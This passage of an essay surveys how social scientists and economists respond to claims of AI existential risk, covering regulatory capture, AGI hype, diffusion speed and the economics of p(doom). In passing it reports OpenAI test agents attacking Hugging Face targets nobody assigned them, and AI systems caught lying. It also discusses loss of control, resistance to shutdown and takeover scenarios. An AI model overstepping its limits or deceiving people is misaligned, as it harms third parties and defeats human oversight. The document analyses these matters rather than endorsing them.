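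LeCun fits neither the ethics camp nor the safety camp. He told Forlini that warnings of extinction are destructive, but he does not side with those who want stricter rules. Häggström places him in a third camp, the accelerationists, who fear above all that excessive caution will delay the benefits of AI. Any two of these camps can unite against the third. At a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued together against Bengio and Max Tegmark over whether the risk was real. Häggström wants the ethics and safety camps to join forces against the accelerationists. Émile Torres instead groups safety researchers with accelerationists, because both movements grew out of the same hopes for a technological utopia. The best grouping depends on the question, since LeCun and Mitchell agree about how likely extinction is but might agree on very little about regulation.

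Häggström found that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected them from both sides. Safety researchers, he found, seldom object to ethicists' work. But he sympathizes with the safety side, and safety researchers can leave ethicists alone without taking them seriously. Bristow and colleagues record ethicists' complaints that safety researchers belittle their concerns as "pet issues", and that some ethicists suffered professionally for raising problems that companies would rather not have discussed.

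Each side also tends to explain where the other's views come from instead of answering its arguments about whether advanced AI would be dangerous. Häggström suggests that ethicists dismiss existential risk partly because they see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so cannot make sense of one that would kill everyone. He admits that this is speculation. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy go further and classify sceptical arguments by the "type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes from the start that the arguments are wrong. On the other side, Torres and Gebru trace the safety community's ideas to eugenics.

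Kapoor and Narayanan fit none of the three camps. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and treat its ability to improve itself as an empirical question. They still expect people and organisations to change slowly, which would limit how fast AI can change society. They count alignment as one defence among several and want much more work on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong. This position has held up better in 2026 than El Louadi's because it never assumed that models would stay weak. It still depends on institutions to slow change, which is less certain if companies hand decisions to AI systems to keep up with competitors.

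## Why political economists and other social scientists set the claim aside

Kapoor and Narayanan are computer scientists, but social scientists have long argued that people and organisations decide how fast a technology changes the world. Political economists, sociologists and scholars of science and technology usually start by asking who owns a machine, who pays for it and who gains when the public is afraid of it. They rarely start with what goals the machine might have. Seven arguments recur in their writing about AI. Some come from Marxists and others from defenders of free markets, so a reader persuaded by one may have reason to doubt another.

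### Who profits from the warning

The most popular argument is that AI companies have a motive to frighten people. On this view, the claim attracts investors, because a product that might end the world must be extraordinarily powerful, and frightened governments may write rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

Economists use the term regulatory capture for an industry gaining control of the rules that govern it. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied a related idea to AI, drawing on the campaign to ban alcohol in the United States. Baptists supported that campaign because they thought drinking was wicked, and bootleggers profited from the ban by selling alcohol after legal sellers had closed. Andreessen compared worried researchers to the Baptists and executives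 who ask for regulation to the bootleggers.

Critics on the left are more concerned with how AI companies promote themselves. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes promises of "transformative effects on society at large" as central to the companies' pitch to investors. Such promises usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the warnings of Sam Altman and Elon Musk "politics masked as predictions" in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He thinks that executives who warn of a catastrophe become the indispensable guardians against it, a role that requires enormous capital and little interference. He adds that since the middle of the last century people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades, a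 timeline that can justify investment now while postponing accountability.

His best evidence is the OpenAI board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. The episode suggests that money mattered more than the company's mission, but not that the product is safe. If the danger is real, it is worrying that the company responsible for managing it has a board that cannot dismiss its chief executive.

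In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) tries to explain why the excitement lasts. What he calls deep hype can keep attracting money for years because its promise lies in an undefined future, where nobody can check it, whereas ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. He also argues that venture capitalists engage in ethical speculation, presenting extreme risk-taking as a duty by backing projects said to safeguard humanity.

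His main example of the investors' outlook, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, is a poor fit because it lists existential risk among the ideas it opposes. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a similar mistake in *AI going rogue?* when they write that Andreessen, Peter Thiel and Vice President Vance helped to move the existential-risk agenda to the centre of American policy. Vance had dismissed such worries in his Paris speech. Some of the people with the most to gain from AI have spent years trying to stop the warnings, which is hard to explain if the warnings are good advertising.

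*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) is a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions. It argues that extinction is a convenient thing for a company to worry about, because profits are safe unless AI escapes control, in which case nobody would be left to care about them. This was a fair point when the worry led mainly to research grants, but it fits less well now that the same worry has led to a bill to ban superintelligence.

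The position paper also looks at the donors. In 2022 a fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who was later one of the four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI. This is good evidence of access but weaker evidence of influence, since only one of the nine forums was devoted to doomsday scenarios. The others dealt with topics such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

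Regulatory capture is easier to test than motives because one can check which rules the companies supported. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models, which would have hindered newcomers. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, even though it would not have applied to small rivals. A defender of the capture theory can reply that the companies want regulation in general but dislike each specific bill. That may be right, but a company that sincerely believed in the danger and disliked the burden of compliance would behave the same way.

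Even if executives were proven to have a motive for making the claim, it could still be true. Their word would count for less, however, and people should look for witnesses who don't stand to profit. Some of these exist. Geoffrey Hinton left Google, Yoshua Bengio is an academic, and Jacob Coxon resigned before any of his Anthropic shares vested. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he was prepared to lose shares that he put at about 85 percent of his family's wealth rather than promise never to criticise the company. Others are harder to classify, such as Jaan Tallinn, who is one of the largest donors to AI safety but was also an early investor in Anthropic.

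In *AI Risks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) applies the suspicion more evenly. He describes several factions, some seeking revenue and others concerned with national security, and warns lawmakers to listen for the subtext in what each one says. Applied to every faction, the argument from interest is a sensible precaution. But public distrust of the people who run AI companies probably makes it more persuasive than it should be as a reason to dismiss the danger.

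### The people behind the machine

In the 1970s the political theorist Langdon Winner asked why people so often feel that technology has escaped human control. Technological change comes quickly and has consequences nobody intended, so it feels like a natural force. But people chose each step, as industrialists did during industrialisation. In *Capital*, Marx described the factory as a monster with demonic power, but he also identified the master who had bought the machines and knew what he wanted from them.

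Marxian critics of the 2023 pause letter dispute its description of AI development as an "out-of-control race". They argue that humanity can't have lost control of AI because most people never had any. Those in power are steering it when governments write national AI strategies, when Washington restricts chip exports to China, and when Saudi Arabia's crown prince draws up plans for a region run by algorithms and robots. The speed of development is also a choice, as it was when Henry Ford organised his assembly line to run as fast as possible.

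Rehak (2025), a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, rejects both the idea that AI will wipe us out and the idea that it will save us. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, he argues that to act, something needs intentions of its own, a grasp of its situation and a moment of decision. AI systems get their goals from outside, and even the randomness in a chatbot's answers is there because developers put it in. He therefore objects to saying that AI decides or takes jobs, because managers abolish jobs and such wording excuses the organisation responsible.

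How people imagine AI may also affect who ends up with power. A year before ChatGPT, *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) criticised the vision of autonomous machines that outperform people in one field after another. It argued that this vision treats intelligence as something a machine has by itself, when intelligence is social, and that it tends to concentrate money and decision-making in an engineering elite. The paper favoured AI that helps people work together.

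Rehak is right about whom to blame when something goes wrong, but people can be responsible for things they don't control. If a dog bites a child, its owner is responsible because he failed to control it. OpenAI owned the agents that broke into Hugging Face, paid for their computers and designed the test, but the agents still attacked targets that nobody had assigned to them. The break-in affected Hugging Face in the same way whether or not the agents had intentions in Rehak's sense.

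Winner's observation is also compatible with a race that nobody controls. Each company can set its own pace but may go faster than it would like because the others do. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter said this about their own industry. Naming the owners is still useful, because a government would then know whose behaviour it would have to change. The FLI letter could have done more to name them, though it was addressed to the laboratories.

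### The corporation as the first runaway optimiser

Ted Chiang, the science-fiction writer whose story became the film *Arrival*, turned the existential claim back on the people making it. In a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he took up Musk's example of an AI built to pick strawberries that keeps improving until it has covered the world with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technology companies are the ones that really behave like this, pursuing growth with total concentration and destroying whatever stands in the way.

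He wrote that the strawberry machine lacks insight, the ability to notice a pattern in one's own behaviour and ask whether it makes sense. Most adults have this ability, but corporations do not, because nothing in a firm's structure makes it question whether it has grown enough. He suspected that when people in Silicon Valley try to imagine a superintelligence, they imagine capitalism without restraints.

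Bareis and colleagues found a more sweeping version in an academic paper by Leggett. He argues that people have already built a superintelligence, a "corporate market machine" that manipulates individuals better than any human can and whose overriding goal is a return on capital.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi are less alarmed by the claim. In The Economist in 2023, they compared language models with markets and bureaucracies, vast impersonal systems that people have lived among for centuries without fully understanding them. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they mock writers who treat AGI as an alchemist's solvent that can dissolve human institutions and leave "only pure, undiluted progress".

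Scott Alexander answered Chiang a few weeks later with a blog post called *Maybe the Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. The title is a fair objection, because a resemblance between two things is no evidence that one of them will never exist. Chiang's guess about where the fear came from is also doubtful, since Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good were writing about such machines in the 1960s and neither ran a technology company. Insight doesn't settle the matter either, since a smoker can understand his habit perfectly and still keep smoking.

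The comparison with corporations overlooks important restraints on them. A corporation consists of people, who can leak its documents, refuse an order or resign publicly. It can act only as fast as those people can meet and make decisions. Governments can fine it or break it up, and it needs customers with wages to spend. An AI that could operate without employees would avoid several of these restraints.

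Where Chiang's comparison between corporations and AI does hold, it makes the danger more credible. Legislators have tried for centuries to make companies serve the public good, with mixed results, even though companies are staffed by people. If it is that hard to specify what we want from a firm, it may be no easier with software. The firms Chiang criticizes are also the ones building the software. Anyone who accepts his view of corporations therefore has reason to take the existential claim more seriously, as some political economists do.

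### Whose values?

People disagree about what they want from an AI system. Many social scientists think alignment research turns this political disagreement into a technical problem for engineers to solve, which they call depoliticisation.

Rehak compares three uses of AI. A factory can use it to predict when a machine will break down, and everyone accepts both the goal and the method. A school can use it to help pupils learn. Most people share that goal but not the method, which may involve collecting data about children's behaviour and friendships. A government can use it to make better decisions, but elections are fought over what counts as better. An optimiser needs a goal before it can start, so it cannot produce agreement on what the goal should be. Rehak makes the same point about world hunger, where the options might include cancelling debts, rewriting trade treaties or giving food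 away, all at somebody's expense.

Jessica Dai, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, observed in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (Reboot magazine, 2023) that alignment researchers talk about saving humanity, while their main methods adjust a chatbot to preferences that a company has collected. Those methods solve a different problem, how to build a product people will pay for. Dai examines the techniques closely, which few of the other critics do, but she spends little time on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

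Dai's description of the daily work was accurate. OpenAI had given a similar one two months earlier, when it said that its methods would not scale to superintelligence. OpenAI and Dai drew different conclusions, and both could be right. The company thought it needed new methods, while Dai thought the talk of extinction made ordinary product development sound grander than it was.

Loi and colleagues argue that the existential framing is so attractive to officials because it appears neutral. Nobody is in favour of extinction, so a policy for preventing it seems to need no vote. Once the discussion moves to calculations, whatever is easy to count has an advantage. The calculations include trillions of future lives but leave out dignity and justice, so a violation of somebody's rights today looks trivial by comparison. The paper recommends assessing each system's effect on fundamental rights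 and giving the people affected a say.

The public has occasionally had a say in how robots and AI are used. In late 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police robots use deadly force, then reversed the decision about a week later after residents protested. No advance in alignment could have settled whether police should have this power, because the robots would have done what the police wanted.

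The usual reply to the depoliticisation critique separates two problems. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that alignment has a technical part, getting values into a machine, and a normative part, deciding which values. Even if a parliament settled every normative question, engineers would still have to make the machine obey. The critique doesn't show that they can, but it does show that technical success would raise the political stakes, since a perfectly obedient AI gives its owner more power than an unreliable one.

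Divya Siddarth, first author of *How AI Fails Us*, has tried to work on both parts. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which she co-founded, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result and later adopted one principle, about disability rights, for its commercial models. So public participation in alignment is technically possible, but Anthropic decided how much of the advice to take, which is more or less what the critics had complained about.

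### AGI as a myth

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, published *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025) in the Journal of Cyber Policy. He is friendlier to markets than the Marxian critics. They fear that talk of superintelligence protects large companies from regulation, while he fears that it will bring too much regulation and central control.

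He is one of the few writers in this group who go through the extinction argument and say where it fails. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), which introduced an early version of his work, lists three fallacies in the argument.

- General intelligence: Mueller thinks the idea of a machine with an all-purpose intelligence like ours is fundamentally flawed.
- Anthropomorphism: people attribute goals, desires and an instinct for self-preservation to machines that have none.
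- Power: people assume that a machine which calculates better than we do could therefore command physical resources and social institutions.

The first objection matters less against Joseph Carlsmith's version of the argument, which does not depend on general intelligence. Carlsmith considers whether a system could outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as persuasion or hacking, and whether it could make plans and understand its own position in the world. A machine could meet all three conditions and still be bad at other tasks, such as writing poetry. As for anthropomorphism, the coffee robot in Stuart Russell's example does not need desires to have a reason to avoid being switched off.

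Mueller makes a much stronger point about power, which is that intelligence alone has never given anyone control of a port or an army. Gary Marcus makes the same point, as do Narayanan and Kapoor.

Several other writers think the word AGI does harm whether or not AI threatens extinction. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* calls it a thought exercise that distracts from better-defined goals. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* collects the industry's prophecies, including Altman's remark that the takeoff has begun and is "much less weird than it seems like it should be". A prediction is hard to test if its author can declare it fulfilled while ordinary life goes on. By February 2026, a commentary in Nature was citing language models' breadth and depth across many fields as evidence that AGI had arrived. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion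 of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, replied that this argument works only if one assumes that behaving intelligently is the same as being intelligent.

This confusion causes practical problems because laws have to define their terms. The Sanders and Casar bill, which defines superintelligence very broadly, is a good example for Mueller's side. But this is a reason to write the law more carefully, and legislators could do so by limiting specific abilities, such as an AI's ability to break into computers or copy itself to another machine, without mentioning AGI.

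### How fast can institutions change?

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, became the best-known alternative to the existential framing. The word "normal" misled many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor write that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact", a passage which the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025) highlights.

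They borrow their main idea from studies of how innovations spread. Narayanan's slides for the talk based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay divide the process into stages. Somebody invents a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Individuals try the products, and finally organisations and habits adapt to them. Each stage has its own speed, and the last is usually the slowest. Factory owners needed decades to benefit much from electric motors, because they first had to rearrange their buildings and work.

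Rapid progress at the first stage is therefore weak evidence about the last. A high test score does not show that a hospital can use the model. The essay's example is a program for detecting sepsis that looked good in development but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Where mistakes can kill people, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

Narayanan and Kapoor engage with the technical argument. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and they discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment in turn. They object to the paperclip story because, they argue, no organisation would give an AI control of anything important until it had proved reliable in less important jobs. They prefer resilience to restricting AI to a few trusted companies, because a single failure at one of those companies could then hurt everybody.

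*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on oliviahelens, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor by disputing their central inference. They argue that because AI's effects will arrive gradually, AI continues the history of earlier technologies and is therefore normal. The post concedes that the effects may well arrive gradually, at least at first, but argues that this does not make AI the same kind of thing as electricity. It also allows that some of their policies may be right for other reasons.

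The argument from slow diffusion seems to have another, more serious gap, which is that slow diffusion protects the public less from AI systems still in testing than from released products. The magazine Prospect contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor with Kokotajlo, who says that researchers are already catching AI systems in lies. Kokotajlo's scenario takes place mostly inside one company. AI companies adopt AI faster than anyone else, and they can use it on their own research without waiting for hospitals or ministries to adopt it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

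In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to their earlier essay. OpenAI's GPT-5 had just disappointed many users, and people who had expected more were starting to agree with the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone persuaded by GPT-5 had possibly misunderstood them, since their view never depended on models being weak. They candidly called the view "almost tautological", but a view that is nearly true by definition is difficult to refute. A legal scholar writing in Jotwell, an online journal of reviews, predicted that the label "normal technology" would produce "constructive misinterpretation". The scholar also noted that their case against rules for speculative dangers does not extend to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or other present harms.

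Their November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani keeps the main claim but concedes more about the technology. It describes a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check, such as proofs and programs, and open-ended ones. If that gap persists, AI could transform mathematics and software while most offices change slowly. How reassuring this is depends on whether AI research turns out to be mostly checkable or mostly open-ended, and it includes a good deal of both.

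Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, also expects society to disrupt the predicted course of events, though less peacefully. He criticises the gradual version of the danger, in which people slide into irrelevance without a fight. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers wrecked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička thinks AI could similarly divide people whose living depends on it from those it has pushed out. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their laws and institutions differ, which would make a single worldwide decline less likely.

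He adds that a prediction can change the outcome. If enough customers believe their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. He calls the equivalent for AI a social singularity, an abrupt change in society that people bring about because they expect a technological one. He published this in August 2026. The next month, a resignation and a few colleagues' estimates set off a political crisis, much of which was a reaction to what insiders expected to happen.

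Jedlička accepts that some of these paths might still end in disempowerment, though he considers the account of how it would happen too simple. His examples support both sides, since the machine-breakers lost. He establishes that a forecast without strikes, riots, elections and wars is a poor one. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it is weak evidence about the total danger, because a society in violent conflict over AI might manage the technology worse.

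### What these disciplines are trained to see

Few of these texts examine the four-step argument that humans could lose control of AI, and those that do usually examine only part of it.

| Text | Response to the existential claim | Does it examine the technical argument? |
|---|---|---|
| O’Sullivan | Brackets it and treats it as a strategy for power | Barely, though he grants that it clarified questions of control |
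| Belsunces Gonçalves | Brackets it and treats it as hype | No |
| Loi and colleagues | Bracket it, while accepting that long-term risks matter | No, they attack the use of probabilities |
| Rehak | Rejects it | Only by denying that AI has agency |
| Chiang | Reinterprets it as a fear of capitalism | Only the idea that a superintelligence would lack insight |
| Dai | Brackets it | She examines alignment methods, but not the case for extinction |
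| Mueller | Rejects it | Yes |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Reject a sudden superintelligence, accept other serious risks | Yes |
| Jedlička | Accepts that it may be true and expects conflict | Only the gradual scenarios |
| Bareis and colleagues | Reject it as a priority for policymakers | They examine its assumptions |

Social scientists set the claim aside in good part because they are trained to study firms, laws and movements that exist. A machine that nobody has built has no archive to read and no workers to interview. Scholars of technology have also watched many promised revolutions fail to arrive. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann gave them the term "speculative ethics" for a common trick in which a writer begins with "if this became possible" and is soon discussing what to do about it, as though the possibility were already established.

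Bareis and colleagues looked for this habit in academic journals. In September 2024 they searched two large databases for papers on AI and existential risk and found 233. After they removed duplicates and papers that barely touched the subject, 81 remained, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. They examined how each paper defined AI and how it dealt with time, probability and the conditions that a runaway AI would need.

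Hardly any of the 81 papers discussed chips, electricity, money, ownership or politics. In nearly all of them, AI grew more capable by itself. The exceptions included Leggett's paper and one by David Thorstad, who pointed out that improvements in AI eventually run into scarce resources and the laws of physics. Many authors also switched from discussing AI to discussing AGI without explanation, and some credited it with consciousness. Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures look more like "wishful worries" than dangers policymakers should prioritize.

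The omission is embarrassing, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. Writers ignored the supply of chips, but this does not show that chips will run short. The sample also leaves out reports, preprints and web forums, where people have made much of the most careful case for the danger. Carlsmith, for example, writes at length in his report about why firms and governments would want to build such systems. The instrumental argument also does not require a conscious machine, so refuting the papers that assume one does not refute it.

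Loi and colleagues distinguish the probability of a coin landing heads, which anyone can check by tossing it many times, from the probability of human-level AI by 2030, which reflects what some experts believe. They suspect that calculating with such figures also favours disasters with short, simple causes. They describe a longer chain in which human rights violations might weaken democracies, weak democracies might fail to cooperate, and a world that cannot cooperate might not survive its next emergency. They think this chain is about as plausible as misaligned AI, yet longtermists give it much less attention.

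Bareis and colleagues add that an author who gives an event a 10 percent chance sounds like an expert, while one who writes only that it could happen seems to be speculating. Evan Hubinger's estimate in September 2026 had roughly this effect, although nobody could say how he had arrived at it.

These are good reasons to distrust p(doom) estimates and to reject calculations in which trillions of hypothetical future people outweigh the people alive now, but they don't show that the danger is small. If nobody has the data to justify an estimate of 10 percent, nobody has the data to justify one in a million either, and a policymaker who ignores the risk is implicitly relying on a low estimate.

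Scientists have assessed unprecedented dangers before. In 1942, physicists working towards the atomic bomb wondered whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. They had no earlier explosions to study, so they calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and concluded that it could not. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. But much of the argument about losing control concerns questions that social scientists know how to investigate, such as whether companies would hand decisions to systems they do not understand, and whether anyone inside those companies could prevent this.

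## Attempts to join political economy and existential risk

Most critics in political economy treat extinction as a topic that competes with ownership and profit for attention. A few writers think the topics belong together. They accept that advanced AI might end humanity, and they look for the cause in how firms and states compete. They have to show that economic pressure makes a catastrophe more likely, and it is harder to show that a different economy would prevent one.

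### Profit and the race

The best-known attempt on the left is *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story by the journalist Garrison Lovely in the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*. Lovely starts from employers' interest in a machine that could do most jobs without tiring, striking or needing a bathroom break. Such a machine would be worth more the less supervision it needed, so firms have a strong reason to build capable systems that act on their own. They have much less reason to pay for safety, because a firm keeps the profit from a risky product while everyone shares the danger.

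Lovely argues that competition then puts cautious companies at a disadvantage. After ChatGPT's sudden success, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, which its employees had called "a pathological liar". Good intentions also don't help much, he argues, once a laboratory needs billions of dollars. DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 but stayed after Google raised their pay. By the time a system was powerful enough to threaten humanity, it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and Lovely thinks it might be harder to shut down than the New York Stock Exchange.

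Lovely explains why the people best placed to stop a dangerous AI system might not do so, assuming only that firms behave as they usually do. This fills a gap in the argument for existential risk, because people who doubt the danger often say that humans would notice such a system and stop it.

Lovely also uses economics to argue against the theory that the industry spreads talk of extinction as advertising. Most of the nearly 700 people who had signed the Statement on AI Risk were academics. Only one signatory ran a publicly traded company, and he was also a major funder of AI safety. Nobody from Amazon, Apple or IBM had signed. Lovely finds it more plausible that technology companies, if they must be blamed for some harm, would prefer it to be abstract and far away, a suspicion he heard from the AI ethics researcher Deborah Raji.

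Lovely ends the story by calling the conflict "capitalism versus humanity", which is too simple. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built enormous nuclear and biological arsenals and ran them carelessly. Lovely later gave a better version in *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, an interview with Current Affairs, another left-wing magazine. He said capitalist competition had driven the recent dangerous practices, but the deeper cause was competition in general, which becomes more frightening between states. On that view, nationalising the laboratories could make matters worse if each government then raced the others.

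Lovely complained that socialists were giving up their say by refusing to consider what future systems could do. Left-wing outlets received him warmly. Nathan Robinson, who interviewed him for Current Affairs, agreed with most of what he said, and Jacobin kept publishing him, including an attack on Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047. But his hosts were often most interested in subjects the left already knew. Robinson said that war frightened him most in the near term. In *Can Humanity Survive AI?* on the radio programme This Is Hell!, Lovely talked about who would get the surplus if machines replaced most workers, and pointed out that nothing could force OpenAI to share its profits as it had promised. Sympathetic editors invited him, so these appearances show that the argument found an audience on the left, but not how many readers it persuaded. By September 2026 Bernie Sanders, a socialist,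 was sponsoring a bill to ban superintelligence, though he may not have got the idea from Lovely.

Friends on the left told Lovely that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, much as Ted Chiang had argued in 2017. Lovely replied in *My Cover Story in Jacobin* that this is "not exactly reassuring".

### An economy that has to grow

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame the pursuit of economic growth. They work in post-growth economics, whose adherents want rich countries to aim for wellbeing within ecological limits rather than GDP growth. They argue that nobody can align AI with human values in an economy that is not aligned with those values.

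O'Neill and colleagues describe several ways in which economic growth could raise the risk. Companies in an arms race for profit and market share neglect safety. Inequality and misinformation weaken the institutions that ought to supervise those companies. If AI made the economy grow explosively, the environment might not survive it, because people tend to consume more when production becomes more efficient, which economists call the rebound effect. O'Neill and colleagues also say that developers in a growth economy would be training AI to pursue exponential growth, and that a superintelligence with that goal might treat people as raw material.

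The last mechanism is the weakest. Developers train models to predict text, to please the people who rate their answers and to complete tasks, not to raise GDP. A model built by a greedy company might not pursue growth, and even a charity could unintentionally produce one with a disastrous goal. The arms race is a much better reason to think the economic system matters, and O'Neill and colleagues largely agree with Lovely on this point.

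They go further than he does in proposing remedies, several of which bear on loss of control.

| Remedy | What it would involve | Likely effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Giving AI several thresholds to meet instead of one quantity to maximise | Less reason to seize ever more resources, but still a reason to avoid shutdown |
| Resource caps | Legal limits on data centres' energy or on computing power | Slower development, for as long as the limits keep up with better methods |
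| AI as a commons | Collective or non-profit ownership, perhaps with an international laboratory modelled on CERN | A weaker race, with the technical problem unchanged |
| Tools instead of agents | Specialised systems that people operate, in place of systems that make decisions for them | A direct reduction, if governments could enforce it |

Satisficing means doing well enough. A machine told to make a hundred paperclips can stop, unlike one told to make as many as possible. But it still fails if somebody switches it off at ninety, and if it is unsure of its count it has a reason to keep checking. The thresholds that O'Neill and colleagues have in mind are also far more ambitious. They suggest asking AI to get humanity into the "Doughnut", the economist Kate Raworth's term for a space in which everyone's basic needs are met without exceeding the planet's limits. That amounts to reorganising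 the world economy, for which a machine would need a great deal of power. The goal would also be easier to reach with fewer people, and making sure that the machine did not choose that solution is the original alignment problem.

Caps on computing would affect the development of dangerous systems more directly. But O'Neill and colleagues themselves report that the smallest model able to solve a given difficult problem has been halving in size every three months. A fixed cap would therefore permit more capable models each year, and legislators would have to keep lowering it.

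Of the proposed remedies, choosing AI tools over agents would do the most to reduce the risk of losing control, since a system that only answers questions has fewer ways to resist people. O'Neill and colleagues take this idea partly from AI safety research, where Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. Economics still helps explain why the remedy would be hard to adopt. Agents are what customers will pay for, so a company that sold only tools would probably lose business to one that sold agents.

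### How much risk is abundance worth?

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) adds human extinction to a standard model of economic growth. Competition pushes firms to hand decisions over to AI because human supervision slows them down, as in the gradual disempowerment scenario. In the model, handing over decisions is also the only way to get explosive growth. Humanity can keep control and have the usual economic growth, or let AI take over and become extremely rich if the AI turns out to be benign.

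The two economists don't try to estimate the chance that it would be. They ask how large a chance of extinction a benevolent planner, acting for everyone, should accept in return for the riches. The planner values consumption by this formula:

u(C) = (C¹⁻ᶿ − 1) / (1 − θ)

C is consumption, measured as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive, and u is its value to the planner. Extinction is worth zero. The parameter θ (theta) measures risk aversion, which here means how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, u is the natural logarithm of C, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value. When θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and u can never exceed 1/(θ − 1). Growiec and Prettner consider a θ of 1.5 realistic, based mainly on studies of individual behavior.

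An example shows how much depends on θ. Suppose that people now consume 100 times the survival minimum, and that an AI has an 80 percent chance of raising this to 10,000 times the minimum and a 20 percent chance of killing everyone.

| | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying at 100 | 4.61 | 1.80 |
| Value of reaching 10,000 | 9.21 | 1.98 |
| Expected value of the gamble | 0.8 × 9.21 = 7.37 | 0.8 × 1.98 = 1.58 |
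| Planner's choice | Gamble | Refuse |
| Highest acceptable chance of extinction | 50 percent | 9 percent |

With θ at 1.5, value can never exceed 2, and people who consume 100 times the minimum already have 1.8. Even infinite wealth would add only 0.2, while extinction would take away all 1.8. For the less risk-averse planner, value has no ceiling, so a hundredfold increase in consumption doubles the value of life and is worth a 50% risk of extinction.

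The full model adds up value over all future years. In the main case, consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without a takeover and by 30 percent with one, and the planner discounts the future at 3 percent a year. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is 45 percent when θ is 1, 0.28 percent when it is 1.5, and about 0.001 percent when it is 2. Two people who agree on the probability of doom could therefore disagree about whether to build the machine because they assume different values of θ.

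The very small figures also depend on a choice of scale. Growiec and Prettner's results fit a starting level of consumption about 47,000 times the survival minimum. That number is close to what an American spends in a year in dollars, which would put the survival minimum at one dollar a year. If the starting level is 100 times the minimum, the same equations give an acceptable risk of about 6 percent when θ is 1.5. That planner is still far more cautious than one with a θ of 1, but 0.28 percent should not be quoted as a measurement.

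Growiec and Prettner also acknowledge that people's attitudes to swings in their own income may be a poor guide to how much risk of extinction humanity should accept, and they call this "uncharted territory". The economist Charles Jones has pointed out that AI might also cure diseases and lengthen lives, which would make the gamble more attractive. Growiec and Prettner accept this but reply that AI could equally help someone design a deadly pathogen.

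They also estimate that, even with θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because, at 30 percent growth, consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years. Actual spending on AI safety is close to zero as a share of the world economy.

The planner is imaginary, and Growiec and Prettner expect the real decision to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies. These people seem unusually willing to take existential risks and may feel that their rivals leave them no choice. The argument expresses mathematically Lovely's complaint that the people who would choose the gamble are not the ones who would have refused it.

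### Dangers that need no rogue machine

All these arguments assume AI much more capable than people. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argued that existing systems could contribute to extinction too. It used the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor. A war between great powers, for example, might not end humanity, but it would make a nuclear or biological catastrophe more likely. AI could also make other catastrophes more likely.

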